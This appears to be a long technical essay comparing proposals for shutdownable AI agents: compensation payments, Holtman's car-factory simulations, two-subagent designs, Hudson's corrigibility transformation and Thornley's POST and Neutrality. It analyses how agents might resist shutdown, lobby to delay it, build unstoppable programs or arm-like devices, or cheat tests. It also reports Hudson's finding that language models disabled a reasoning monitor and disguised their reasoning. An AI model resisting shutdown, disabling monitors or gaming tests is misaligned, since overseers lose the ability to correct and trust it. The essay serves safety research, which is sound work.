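| Fixed total, K | 10S + K(1 − S) | 6S + K(1 − S) | Never, if S is above 0 | Yes, unless K is 10 |
| Value of carrying on | 10 | 6 | Never | No |

A proposal to "compensate the agent" could mean any of the last three rows, so readers need the formula to judge it.

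The payment in the last row has to be accurate. Suppose it is calculated as if the rest of Slow were worth 9 instead of 10. Slow is then worth 9 + S, and the agent would give up as much as 0.41 to raise S from 0.49 to 0.9. It would still choose Slow at every S, because Slow is worth at least 9 and Fast only 6. If Fast yielded 9.5, the agent would also hurry when S fell below 0.5. Even a small error therefore gives the agent some incentive to influence its shutdown, but it gives an incentive to hurry only if the quick plan is nearly as good as the slow one. The same arithmetic applies to partial payments that people might offer a system due for replacement.

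If the agent expects people to undo its work after a shutdown, stopping is worth less to it, and the payment rises to make up the difference. But the agent receives nothing if people undo the work while it is still running, so it might still choose an irreversible step to guard against that. The payment also does not make the agent cautious. If Fast yielded 11, the agent would delete the files at every value of S.

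### Why the probability of shutdown cancels

The result in the last row of the table doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Take any state the agent can reach, and let W be the expected utility of continuing from it. Let h be the probability that someone shuts the agent down in that state. If the payment makes being stopped worth W as well, the state's value is

(1 − h)W + hW = W

and h has disappeared. The agent compares plans by the rewards and states they lead to, and none of these values now depends on the chance of shutdown. It therefore has no reason to change its plan when h changes, and no reason to give anything up to change h. Working backwards from the last step of the task, W turns out to be what the agent would expect if shutdown were impossible.

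The equality has to hold in every state, including states the agent reaches by interfering with the button. It also has to hold by the agent's own estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) say in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that their methods likewise have to use the agent's model of the world wherever it differs from the truth.

Soares and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their three-step model. Before their agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is sure nobody will press it.

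Armstrong and O'Rourke's analysis also shows why an agent can have one incentive without the other when the equality fails. They distinguish between making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to manipulate it, and effective disbelief, which makes the agent act as if an event could never happen. They explain effective disbelief by comparing an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one that is unsure but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because the second agent receives the same reward on heads whatever it bets. Their argument assumes that the agent can't affect the coin. In the third row of the table, a fixed total likewise removes the incentive to hurry but leaves the agent a reason to influence shutdown if it can.

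Their main example shows how the reverse could happen. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards by serving drinks to people who wear them, so it soon gives everyone a wristband. One remedy bases the reward on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't change that, so it stops handing out wristbands to create customers, but it still serves or refuses people according to how likely they are to be adults. A similar rule for shutdown might stop an agent from trying to change the odds of being shut down while leaving it free to plan around them, which is what makes it hurry.

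Armstrong and O'Rourke also count safe interruptibility among the indifference methods. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 version as a rule for behaviour instead of a new reward. The agent pursues its original goal unless it receives a shutdown signal, and then it shuts down. According to Hudson, this requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. Like the game-playing system MuZero, such an agent has no shutdown distribution to change or plan around, so neither incentive can arise. However, a more capable agent may well learn that it has an off-switch.

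### What the agent ignores

An agent that plans as if it will never be shut down makes poor use of what it knows. If S is 0.05, a fully compensated agent still chooses Slow, even though the files will probably remain uncopied and the disks full. The company might prefer an agent that used the little time it had to write up its notes for a successor. Full compensation removes this harmless kind of haste along with the dangerous kind. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length of run is, but unlike a fully compensated agent, it still considers the short runs when it chooses a plan.

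The agent would also accept absurd bets against its own shutdown, since the compensation would make up any loss. Designers could get similar behaviour by making the agent actually believe that nobody will press the button. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues against this, because an advanced AI could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and might try to change them back.

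More seriously, the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it writes a program to do the copying. Making the program obey the shutdown button would lower the agent's utility by 0.01. Leaving this out would cause a disaster if the button were pressed, with a value of −1,000 under the agent's shutdown utility function. The agent still leaves it out, because the compensation would grow by as much as the disaster lowered the value of shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice however small the gain and however bad the consequences. They consider the flaw hard to fix because the compensation itself causes it.

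They also found that the influence incentive can return. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility of carrying on without a press is 10. The agent is paid that amount when the arm presses the button on tails, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to frightening people into pressing it after any disappointment.

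As the derivation above shows, the equality holds on average but fails once the coin has landed tails, when carrying on is worth 0 and being stopped is worth 10. Armstrong's 2010 method would compare only worlds with the same history, including the tails result. But the arm ensures that no world has tails without a press, so the comparison would require dividing zero by zero. Armstrong recommended a quantum event partly to avoid this kind of error.

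*Indifference utility functions* describes a way around the problem. The designers give every press a small chance of failing, and base the compensation on the utility the agent would expect if the press failed. In the coin example, a failed press still leaves the agent with tails and a utility of 0, so it gains nothing from the arm. The agent then plans as if people might press the button but the press would never work.

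### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a payment of this kind in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and lobby. The public will eventually turn against petrol cars and press a button that changes the agent's goal. If the agent doesn't lobby, this happens at the end of step 6. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The simulated agent predicts everything perfectly, so its choices reflect its incentives rather than how well it has learned.

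Holtman varied the agent's lobbying power, the number of steps by which one round of lobbying moves the button press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power.

| Lobbying power | What the uncorrected agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Built petrol cars until the press, then electric cars |
| 0.2 | Lobbied once, shortly before the press |
| 0.5 | Lobbied almost continuously from the start until the press |
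| 1 | Built petrol cars for a few steps, then lobbied continuously |
| 2 | Alternated between lobbying and full production, with no press |
| 5 | Lobbied once every few steps, with no press |

The first attempt was to change the reward for an electric car after the button press. With lobbying power at 0.6, a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. A fixed reward therefore has to be set exactly right before the agent starts work. If people wait until the press to choose the reward, the agent has a reason to lobby them about the amount.

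In Holtman's correction, the agent calculates the payment when the button is pressed, as the value of continuing with the old goal minus the value of pursuing the new one. At every level of lobbying power he compared, from 0.2 to 5, the corrected agent built petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, and it never lobbied.

Another of his simulations comes close to a plan test. The agent could give up a step of production to install an upgrade that doubled its output of petrol cars. It installed the upgrade even at step 6, immediately before a press that it had predicted exactly, and never used it. It was also unwilling to prepare for the long period of electric production after the press, and upgraded the electric line only if the improved line would be worth more than building petrol cars straight away. This behaviour is the opposite of haste, and it would be expensive in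 a real factory.

The corrected agent also neglected equipment that it would need only after the button press. In one run, electric production was going to fail at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3. The agent kept the car and later could build nothing. Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the agent's prospects under the new goal fall below a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

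Holtman also replies to Soares and colleagues' conclusion that a compensated agent has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. He attributes part of this conclusion to their model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. When he put the function inside the simulated world, the corrected agent refused changes to it that would have led to materially different behaviour. However, it agreed to remove the correction in exchange for 6 extra petrol cars, then went back to lobbying. An additional penalty for changing the function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman notes that a penalty this large could lead an agent to waste resources on protection against giant meteorites, or make it easy to blackmail.

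Holtman's reply doesn't settle the case of machines that the agent builds. When the agent could build a second petrol line, the corrected version was indifferent to whether the new line could be stopped, and only the version with the minimum-prospects penalty preferred one that could. The two lines cost the same in this test, and the stoppable one shut down on a signal from the main agent. If it had responded directly to the button, the agent's estimate of its earnings under the old goal would have included a line that stopped at the press, giving the agent a reason to prefer the unstoppable one. The penalty would outweigh that reason here, because an unstoppable petrol line does great damage under the new goal. But the penalty wouldn't apply to a line that made only petrol engines, since the new goal counts finished cars. For such cases Holtman relies on the agent's ordinary incentive to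 keep control of its own machines.

He also tried applying only 90% of the correction. The agent then gave some weight to what would happen after the press and avoided the unstoppable line, but it also began to lobby a little. With this design, the agent prepares for the press only if it also cares about when the press comes.

### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

Wentworth and Lorell's two-subagent proposal is meant to avoid this trade-off by giving each concern to a separate subagent. The first pursues the ordinary goal and plans as if nobody will press the button, while the second wants a good shutdown and plans as if somebody will. The agent takes an action only if both subagents accept it, and otherwise takes a default action. For longer tasks, the design has one subagent for each time the button could first be pressed, and one for the case where it is never pressed.

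Each subagent is willing to give up control in the case it considers impossible, so they agree that the first will take over if the button stays unpressed and the second will take over if someone presses it. Until then, every action has to be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The second subagent would veto a copying program that ignored the button, whereas a compensated agent has no reason to reject one.

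Both subagents treat the button as set to pressed or unpressed from outside, so neither sees any point in influencing it. Their assumption also differs from the reasoning that led to the coin-pressing arm, because they don't treat the button's state as evidence about how the coin landed.

None of the subagents uses the real shutdown distribution. The first values Slow at 10 and Fast at 6 even if S is 0.05. The second would veto Fast if its shutdown goal included leaving the company's files intact, but it might accept Fast if the goal were only that the agent stop. The design therefore removes the ordinary motive for haste, provided the subagents' bargaining power doesn't depend on the odds of shutdown. Whether it also prevents irreversible damage depends on what the designers include in the shutdown goal.

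The veto can also block useful work. If the default is to do nothing and the second subagent is content with that, it will reject everything else, including Slow. The proposal also gives the agent no reason to protect the people who operate the button, because both subagents treat the button's state as given. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident that the agent will leave the button alone than they are about the rest of the argument, partly because the agent could bet with outsiders whose beliefs are more realistic.

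### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson applies compensation to any update of an agent's goal, with shutdown as one example. In his method, the designers first let the agent refuse updates without losing anything, so that it has no reason to work to prevent people from sending them. Next, they reward each action according to the long-run value the agent would expect from it under the original goal if it refused every update, whether or not it actually refuses. Finally, they add a small bonus for accepting an update.

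Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can go straight to its target or detour to a button that blocks such requests. Under the original goal, going straight and refusing the request is best. After the transformation, going straight and accepting has that same value plus the bonus, so the agent accepts. The agent maximizes only the reward for its current action, but it can still choose a slow plan because that reward is a prediction of long-run value. As long as no update request arrives, the transformed agent performs as well as the original.

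The agent therefore plans with a shutdown distribution in which requests through approved channels never take effect. If all shutdowns come through such channels, Slow is worth 10 and Fast is worth 6 at every S. This result depends on the agent losing nothing when it refuses a request, and Hudson warns that blocking an update in any other way must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Holtman's agent had the same weakness. It left the button alone if disabling it reduced production by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and interfered if production rose by 1%.

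Hudson tested a version of the transformation on three language models, using instructions in the prompt instead of training. The models had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it found that they intended to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. When given a way to disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time if told to pass the tests and 1% of the time if given the transformed goal. The transformed goal also reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from about 17% to 0.1%.

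The models tried to cheat about as often with the transformed goal (92.2% of cases) as with the ordinary goal and the same means of disabling the monitor (87%). The instructions reduced their interference with the monitor but not the cheating it was meant to catch. Hudson acknowledges that an agent that accepts updates may still do serious damage before anyone can request one. His experiment didn't vary the chance of shutdown, so it provides no evidence about haste.

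The transformation covers only the channels that the designers approve. One of Hudson's simulated environments has two kinds of shutdown tile, and the agent is meant to disable the unapproved kind and accept the other. An agent that can't disable an unapproved threat still has to plan around it. Suppose the company's approved channel is a shutdown command, but the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that a technician will cut the power before step 3. The transformed agent values Slow at 4.9 and deletes the files.

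## Proposals that remove preferences about when shutdown comes

Even a small error in a compensation payment gives the agent an incentive to influence its shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents that don't rank long runs against short ones, so that no payment has to balance the two exactly.

### What POST requires

A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown. Its length is the number of steps before the shutdown. POST, which stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, has two parts:

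1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. For example, a POST agent that wants paperclips always takes 50 paperclips over 5 if both runs last three steps, but it picks at random between 5 paperclips in a two-step run and 50 in a three-step run.

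This is different from a tie. Someone who liked pistachio and mint ice cream equally would choose the mint once the shop improved it with chocolate chips. But another person might pick either flavour on different days, and keep doing so after the shop adds the chips, even though she always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Decision theorists call preferences like hers incomplete. Some changes could still decide her choice. For example, if the shop put raisins in the mint, she might pick pistachio every time. But no improvement to a long run, however large, makes a POST agent prefer it to a short one.

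The agent can have almost any preferences among runs of the same length. Thornley applies his argument both to an agent that wants paperclips and to one that wants money in its user's bank account. He thinks POST is easier to train than a dislike of resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts, for example, but avoiding it by satisfying the user doesn't. His training method gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so no one has to decide what counts as resistance.

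A series of trades can lead some agents with incomplete preferences to pay for something they could have had for free. An agent that noticed this might fill in the missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his reply requires only that a trained agent can do it.

### From POST to Neutrality

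An agent can rarely foresee exactly what its choices will lead to, so it usually chooses between lotteries over possible futures. This raises a worry about POST. If the agent saw resisting shutdown as choosing a long run and allowing it as choosing a short one, it would choose between them at random and so sometimes resist.

Thornley answers that a competent agent, whatever it does, gives some probability to being stopped after each possible number of steps. An agent that gave one of these lengths zero probability could never change its mind, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept a bet that lost it everything at that length and gained it nothing at any other. So resisting and allowing shutdown lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities. Thornley calls such options same-length lotteries.

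Thornley then extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, the agent doesn't prefer any outcome of one to any outcome of the other, so it would be odd for it to prefer one lottery as a whole. For lotteries that share only some lengths, the argument is longer. Thornley lists six prospects, each with one outcome in each of three equally likely states. Every prospect is better than the next in two of the states and not worse in the third, where the runs differ in length, and the sixth is better than the first in the same way. An agent that ranked partly overlapping lotteries by such comparisons would have cyclic preferences.

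The next condition is If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. If an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it prefers not to give anything up to make some of them more likely than others. The ice cream customer who won't bribe the server to bias the wheel satisfies this condition. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this behaviour. For example, if a coffee-fetching agent has no preference between two identical cups, bribing the barista for the one on the right would waste its user's money, and training would discourage that.

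Together, these conditions imply **Neutrality**. When two options have the same possible lengths, the agent chooses one if it is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length. This comparison doesn't depend on the probabilities of the lengths, so the agent never gives up anything of value to change them.

The paperclip agent that resisted shutdown in Thornley's example would now allow it:

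| Shutdown comes after | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| 2 steps | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

A neutral agent ignores the averages that favoured Resist and compares the options one row at a time. Allow is better by one paperclip in each row, so the agent chooses Allow, and would do so even if Resist raised the chance of a second step to 0.9999.

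### Why resistance has to cost something

The result depends on the agent losing a paperclip by resisting. Thornley calls the general assumption Resisting Shutdown is Costly. It means that for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at some. He also assumes Maximality, which means that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. An agent that satisfies Neutrality and Maximality never resists shutdown when resisting is costly. Under a parallel assumption about causing shutdown, the agent never causes it either.

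Thornley thinks the assumption holds almost always, because resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. The main exceptions he discusses are accidents, such as a factory built on top of the shutdown button, and cases where the agent can learn something from the length of a run. If an agent could prevent shutdown without using any resources, Neutrality would not rule it out. The agent would have no reason to choose either way, so it might sometimes prevent shutdown. Testers should therefore make sure that every way of influencing shutdown they offer uses a little of something the agent needs for its goals, and engineers should do the same in real systems.

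The deterrent to resisting shutdown doesn't have to be large. Thornley suggests training agents to dislike resisting, or announcing that people will stop trading with agents that resist. Even a dislike that an ordinary agent would overcome for a large enough gain would stop an agent that is neutral about when shutdown comes, because the neutral agent gains nothing by running longer.

### Exploit or Invest

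Allow and Resist differ in how they affect shutdown, so a test for haste needs two plans that leave the shutdown distribution unchanged and produce their results at different times. Thornley gives such a case to show that his agents can be useful. An agent that wants money in its user's account can choose Exploit, which adds $1 at the first step and nothing later, or Invest, which adds nothing at the first step and $3 at the second if the agent is still running. Under either plan, there is a 1% chance that someone stops the agent before the second step.

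Exploit is better by $1 if the run lasts one step, and Invest is better by $2 if it lasts two. Neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't determine the choice.

Neutrality is a reason to expect that an agent has no incentive to influence its shutdown, but it doesn't show whether the agent will hurry beforehand. For example, an agent could weigh each possible length by the current odds of shutdown and ignore any effect its own actions have on those odds. This agent would satisfy Neutrality, because an option that is better at some length and worse at none always has the higher weighted total. But it would still invest when early shutdown was unlikely and exploit when it was likely.

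### How Neutrality+ settles the choice

**Neutrality+** fills the gap by having the agent add up each option's expected utility at each possible length, without weighting by the probabilities of the lengths, and choose the option with the larger total. Exploit yields 1 at each length, for a total of 2. Invest yields 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

These figures must be on a common scale before anyone can add them. If designers want an extra dollar to count equally in one-step and two-step runs, they train the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses. In one, the agent earns $1 in a one-step run or nothing in a two-step run. In the other, it earns nothing in a one-step run or $1 in a two-step run. Thornley calls this method the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He proves that if the agent's preferences are transitive and satisfy a weak form of the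 independence axiom, one such comparison fixes the relative scale of two run lengths for all other choices.

His derivation of Neutrality+ reduces hard comparisons to easy ones. Neutrality makes the agent prefer Invest to a slightly worse option that yields 0 in a one-step run and 2.8 in a two-step run, with the two lengths equally likely. The yardstick makes it indifferent to moving 1.2 of that from the long run to the short one, which leaves 1.2 and 1.6. These beat Exploit's 1 and 1 at both lengths, so Neutrality applies again. The agent therefore prefers Invest to Exploit by transitivity, and the derivation doesn't use the real odds of shutdown.

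If the chance of early shutdown rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the value of Invest to an ordinary maximiser falls from $2.97 to $0.03, while Exploit is still worth $1. The maximiser switches to Exploit once that chance passes two thirds. The neutral+ agent's totals are still 2 for Exploit and 3 for Invest, so it still invests. By the plan test, it has no haste incentive.

### The weights on trajectory lengths

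Besides making addition possible, the scales effectively give each run length a weight, which the designers choose. If they train the agent to value an extra dollar in a one-step run as much as an extra 50 cents in a two-step run, it acts as if one-step runs were half as likely as two-step runs. Thornley notes that designers can make a neutral+ agent act as if it had any probability distribution over lengths.

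In the running example, suppose the agent can run for one, two or three steps, and the weights on these lengths add up to 1. Fast yields 6 at every length, so it is worth 6. Slow yields 10 only in a three-step run, so it is worth 10 times the weight on length 3. An ordinary maximiser uses the same formula with S in place of the weight. Both agents therefore switch from Fast to Slow when the weight or S rises above 0.6.

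With equal weights, Slow is worth only 3.33, so the agent chooses Fast. Raising the weight on length 3 to 0.9 makes Slow worth 9, so the agent chooses Slow.

| Real chance of reaching step 3 (S) | Ordinary maximiser | Neutral+, equal weights | Neutral+, weight of 0.9 on length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| 0.5 | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| 0.05 | Fast | Fast | Slow |

Neither neutral+ agent would give up anything to change S, and neither changes its plan when S changes. But the agent with equal weights deletes the files even when it is almost certain to have time to copy them. It behaves as an impatient agent would, and the company loses its files, but it isn't hasty in the sense defined earlier because it isn't reacting to a greater risk. A proposal that relies on Neutrality+ should therefore state the weights, because nobody can predict whether the agent will take its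 time without knowing them.

The effect of equal weights depends on how many lengths the agent considers possible. If it can run for up to ten steps and keeps its result after step 3, Fast totals 60 and Slow totals 80, so the agent chooses Slow. With five possible lengths, the plans tie at 30, and with fewer, the agent chooses Fast. Dividing the time before step 3 into smaller steps favors Fast, because it adds lengths at which Slow yields nothing.

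Thornley's comparison with a person who can't affect her chance of dying is a poor guide here. He assumes her chance of dying soon is small, in which case she would make long-term plans. If that chance rose, she would switch to the short book, whereas a neutral+ agent with fixed weights would continue with the long one. To make the agent more like her, designers would have to update its weights whenever the real odds of shutdown changed, and it would then have a haste incentive without an influence incentive.

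### Compared with compensated agents

Thornley claims several advantages over Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals, including avoiding agents that "make long-term investments" even when shutdown will very probably come before the investments pay off. That is a fair criticism of a fully compensated agent, which chooses Slow when S is 0.05. But the neutral+ agent with a weight of 0.9 on length 3 does the same, and so does the agent in Exploit or Invest when early shutdown is 99% likely.

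The real but narrower advantage of a neutral+ agent is that its designers can choose which shutdown odds it plans for, while compensated agents always plan as if nobody will stop them. If a company knows that it interrupts most jobs after two steps, it can train the agent to plan for short runs. The choice is only as good as the company's forecast, and the company has to retrain the agent if conditions change. A company worried about irreversible shortcuts can instead give long runs more weight than their probability justifies, and accept that some work will be left unfinished.

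Thornley also says that compensated agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands, as in the example of the copying program that ignored the button. A neutral+ agent may have that incentive because it gives short runs some weight. If a press after one step would cause the disaster worth −1,000, and runs of that length have a weight of only 0.001, the agent counts the disaster as a loss of 1 and makes the program obey.

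That holds only if the agent's preferences count what happens after a press as a disaster. Suppose it only wants the files off the disks and counts work that continues after its shutdown. A copying program that nobody can stop then yields 10 at every length. With a weight of 0.9 on length 3, Slow is worth 9, so the agent would give up as much as 1 to build the unstoppable program. With equal weights, its best ordinary plan is Fast, worth 6, so it would give up as much as 4. Caring about short runs gives the agent a motive for lock-in that a fully compensated agent lacks. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to create other agents is to copy itself exactly, and that the copies would be neutral too. He adds that people could watch for attempts to make new non-neutral agents more easily than for every form of resistance. His argument is weaker for ordinary software, because a simple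 copying program is much easier to write than a new agent.

Finally, a neutral+ agent doesn't need false beliefs. It can know exactly how its actions affect its shutdown and still not care, so learning the truth won't change its behaviour.

### Recklessness

An agent that gives up nothing to avoid shutdown also has no reason to avoid conduct that will get it shut down. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that can earn money for its user by working or stealing:

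| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Money added at step 1 | $1 | $2 |
| Chance of shutdown before step 2 | 1% | 99% |
| Money added at step 2 if still running | $100 | $100 |
| Expected total | $100 | $3 |

Steal is better by $1 whether the agent stops after one step or runs for two. A neutral agent therefore steals every time, and its user's expected balance falls from $100 to $3.

This is a different fault from haste. The agent makes shutdown likely itself and disregards that effect, whereas a hasty agent takes a quick result because it cares about losing a later one. Both options have payoffs at the same two steps, so the agent isn't bringing anything forward, and it isn't responding to news that shutdown has become more likely. Changing the weights can stop an agent from choosing Fast, but it won't stop this agent from stealing, because Steal is better at both lengths.

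Recklessness follows from Neutrality, so designers can't remove it without also losing the protection against influence. Neutrality also means the threat of shutdown won't deter the agent. A fine would deter it, because the agent would have less money in the account at some trajectory length.

Thornley makes three replies. First, any agent that doesn't fully share human values will sometimes do things people dislike. Second, the damage from the agent's bad choice is limited because the agent lets people stop it. Third, people can then retrain the agent as often as they need to. If they teach it to dislike illegal acts, so that stealing is worth 0 instead of 2 at the first step, Work becomes better at both lengths and the agent chooses it. On this view, only POST has to be right at the first attempt, and people can improve the rest of the agent's preferences by trial and error.

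The first reply is sound, but the other two assume that people can recover from the error. A bank can return stolen money, but if the agent deletes the only copy of an archive, stopping and retraining it protects the next archive without restoring the first. Trial and error is a good plan for reversible mistakes, but while it goes on, someone has to make sure the agent can't take irreversible actions.

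### What counts as shutdown

Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal, so a neutral agent, which doesn't care when shutdown comes, can still prefer not to be wrecked. His example is a robot that collects rubbish and expects the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road immediately, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 at each of four steps and a 50% chance of being wrecked and earning nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits one step for the traffic to clear, it earns 3. Being wrecked doesn't count as shutdown, so shutdown comes at step 5 in every case. The robot can therefore prefer the option that earns more, and it waits.

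The same definition does not cover every way of stopping the agent. Suppose the technician might cut the power before step 3, and that this sends no shutdown signal. The agent then treats a power cut like being hit by a car. If the chance of a power cut is 51%, Slow yields an average of 4.9 in three-step runs instead of 10. Even with a weight of 0.9 on length 3, Slow is now worth 4.41, and the agent deletes the files. It would also give up as much as 3 to make the power supply secure. Both incentives return in full for any stop the definition doesn't cover, so it has to include every method people might use in an emergency.

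### Trajectory length as evidence

A neutral+ agent ignores the probability of each length, but it still considers what it could infer about the world from each length. Thornley describes a version of Allow and Resist in which an agent that resisted and was still running would conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resist then yields 0 and 10, while Allow still yields 1 and 3. Neutrality no longer determines the choice. Under Neutrality+ with equal scales, the agent resists because Resist totals 10 and Allow totals 4. It gives up a paperclip at the first step and changes its shutdown distribution, so the price test would record an influence incentive.

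Thornley thinks such cases will cause little trouble. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals, and he expects agents to be less sure about people than about their own power. An agent would also take survival as stronger evidence of its power if it had hardly tried to resist. In a fuller version of the example, the agent can resist with very few resources and expects 11 paperclips if it survives. It prefers this to resisting properly, although such weak resistance raises the chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. As the agent learns more about its power and about people, it learns less from surviving, while resisting still takes the same resources.

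These expectations about typical agents are reasonable, but they are less certain than the proof they qualify. Whether a case is harmless depends on the agent's beliefs, and designers know less about those beliefs than about the penalties they impose.

An agent can also seem to hurry because the length of a run is evidence about whether its work will be kept. Suppose operators who grow suspicious are more likely to stop the agent and also more likely to delete its copied files. The agent ignores the higher chance of being stopped. But if the higher chance of losing the files brings the expected value of Slow in a three-step run below about 6.7, an agent with a weight of 0.9 on that length switches to Fast. It does so to avoid losing its work, and a tester who used suspicion to vary the odds of shutdown would mistake this for a response to shutdown. If a random device stops the agent instead,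 the length of a run gives no information about whether the files will be kept.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that builds an arm that presses its shutdown button after an unlucky coin toss. Thornley accepts that his agents have a similar incentive to arrange in advance to resist shutdown after good news or seek it after bad news. He calls this "managing the news".

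In his example, an agent earns $1 at each of the first two steps and sees the result of a coin toss. After a bad toss, it will run for a third step and earn nothing more. After a good toss, someone will probably stop it before the third step, but it would earn $3 if it ran for that step. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is good.

| | Don't interfere | Build the robot |
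|---|---|---|
| Good toss, stopped after two steps | 40% | 10% |
| Good toss, runs for three steps | 10% | 40% |
| Bad toss, runs for three steps | 50% | 50% |
| Average earnings in a two-step run | $2 | $2 |
| Average earnings in a three-step run | $2.50 | $3.33 |

The robot changes which tosses lead to three-step runs, but it doesn't increase what the agent earns after either toss in a run of a given length. More of the three-step runs now follow a good toss, so their average earnings rise, and a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so is free.

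Thornley replies that the agent has to be able to bind itself before the news arrives. Once it has seen a good toss, resisting leaves it worse off at every length, so it allows shutdown. Building the robot also takes resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent's totals with equal scales are 4.5 for leaving things alone and 3.33 for building the robot, so it leaves things alone.

A price of $1 deters the agent, but a smaller one may not. On the same figures, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot, and with a weight of 0.9 on three-step runs it would pay up to 75 cents. This willingness to pay is an influence incentive by the definition used here, even though the agent has no such incentive once the coin has landed. A price test run only after the agent has all its information would miss this incentive, so the tester should also offer levers that work conditionally, before some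 uncertain event that matters to the agent.

Thornley gives two more reasons for thinking the problem is small. First, a neutral agent chooses the cheapest way to bind itself, even if people are almost certain to notice and stop it. It would rather build a robot openly for 50 cents, with a 99% chance of immediate shutdown, than build one secretly for $1. Second, if a cheap method were secret, the agent would probably do best to use it to commit to shutting itself down at once unless it received the very best news. People would then lose the agent's work but would seldom face resistance.

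The same reversal in an agent's preferences after the news gives it a reason to rewrite them, because someone could exploit the reversal through a series of trades. Thornley replies similarly that rewriting its own preferences would be difficult for the agent and use a lot of resources, and that the method using the fewest resources would probably be easy to see.

### What POST costs in performance

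Thorstad objects that POST agents reason like a tax-dodger who says that he will either go to jail for not paying or he won't, that he would be better off with the money in both cases, and that he therefore shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. A POST agent similarly does the best it can for each length of run and ignores how its own actions affect that length.

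Thorstad directs the objection at *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to choose at random between runs of different lengths. In his example, an agent collects coins on a grid that contains two. The game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a button. A standard agent tends to press the button so that it has time to collect both coins. The trained agent presses it only some of the time. Yet both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare an agent only with the best possible result in a run of the same length. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, since the grid could contain any number of coins that an agent can reach only in a long run. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

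Thornley had already answered a similar analogy, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, you would rather have kept the $10, but paying is sensible because it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that this reasoning depends on your preferring to pay and find the car intact than to keep the money and find it damaged. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long, productive run over a short one.

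This defends the agent's rationality, but the agent's user has the preference the agent lacks. She would much rather have $100 than $3, even if the agent reasoned correctly from its own point of view. Thorstad's complaint about performance therefore stands. He calls the loss a safety tax and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

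Some of the tax is intended. An agent that goes out of its way to prolong its run so that it can collect more coins has the influence incentive that POST is meant to remove. In deployment, pressing Thorstad's button would only make a longer run more likely and would require a detour, so a neutral+ agent would never press it. The loss in Work or Steal is different, because nobody wanted the agent to disregard the consequences of theft. Retraining can recover some of that loss, but only for one kind of misconduct at a time.

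How much usefulness the agent loses also depends on the job. If its actions have no effect on how long it runs, and its weights match the real odds, it makes the same choices as an ordinary maximiser and is just as useful. A file-copying job that the company stops on a fixed schedule comes close to this. The agent loses more usefulness in a year of work for a client who decides each month whether to keep it, because an agent that doesn't mind being dismissed has less reason to keep the client satisfied.

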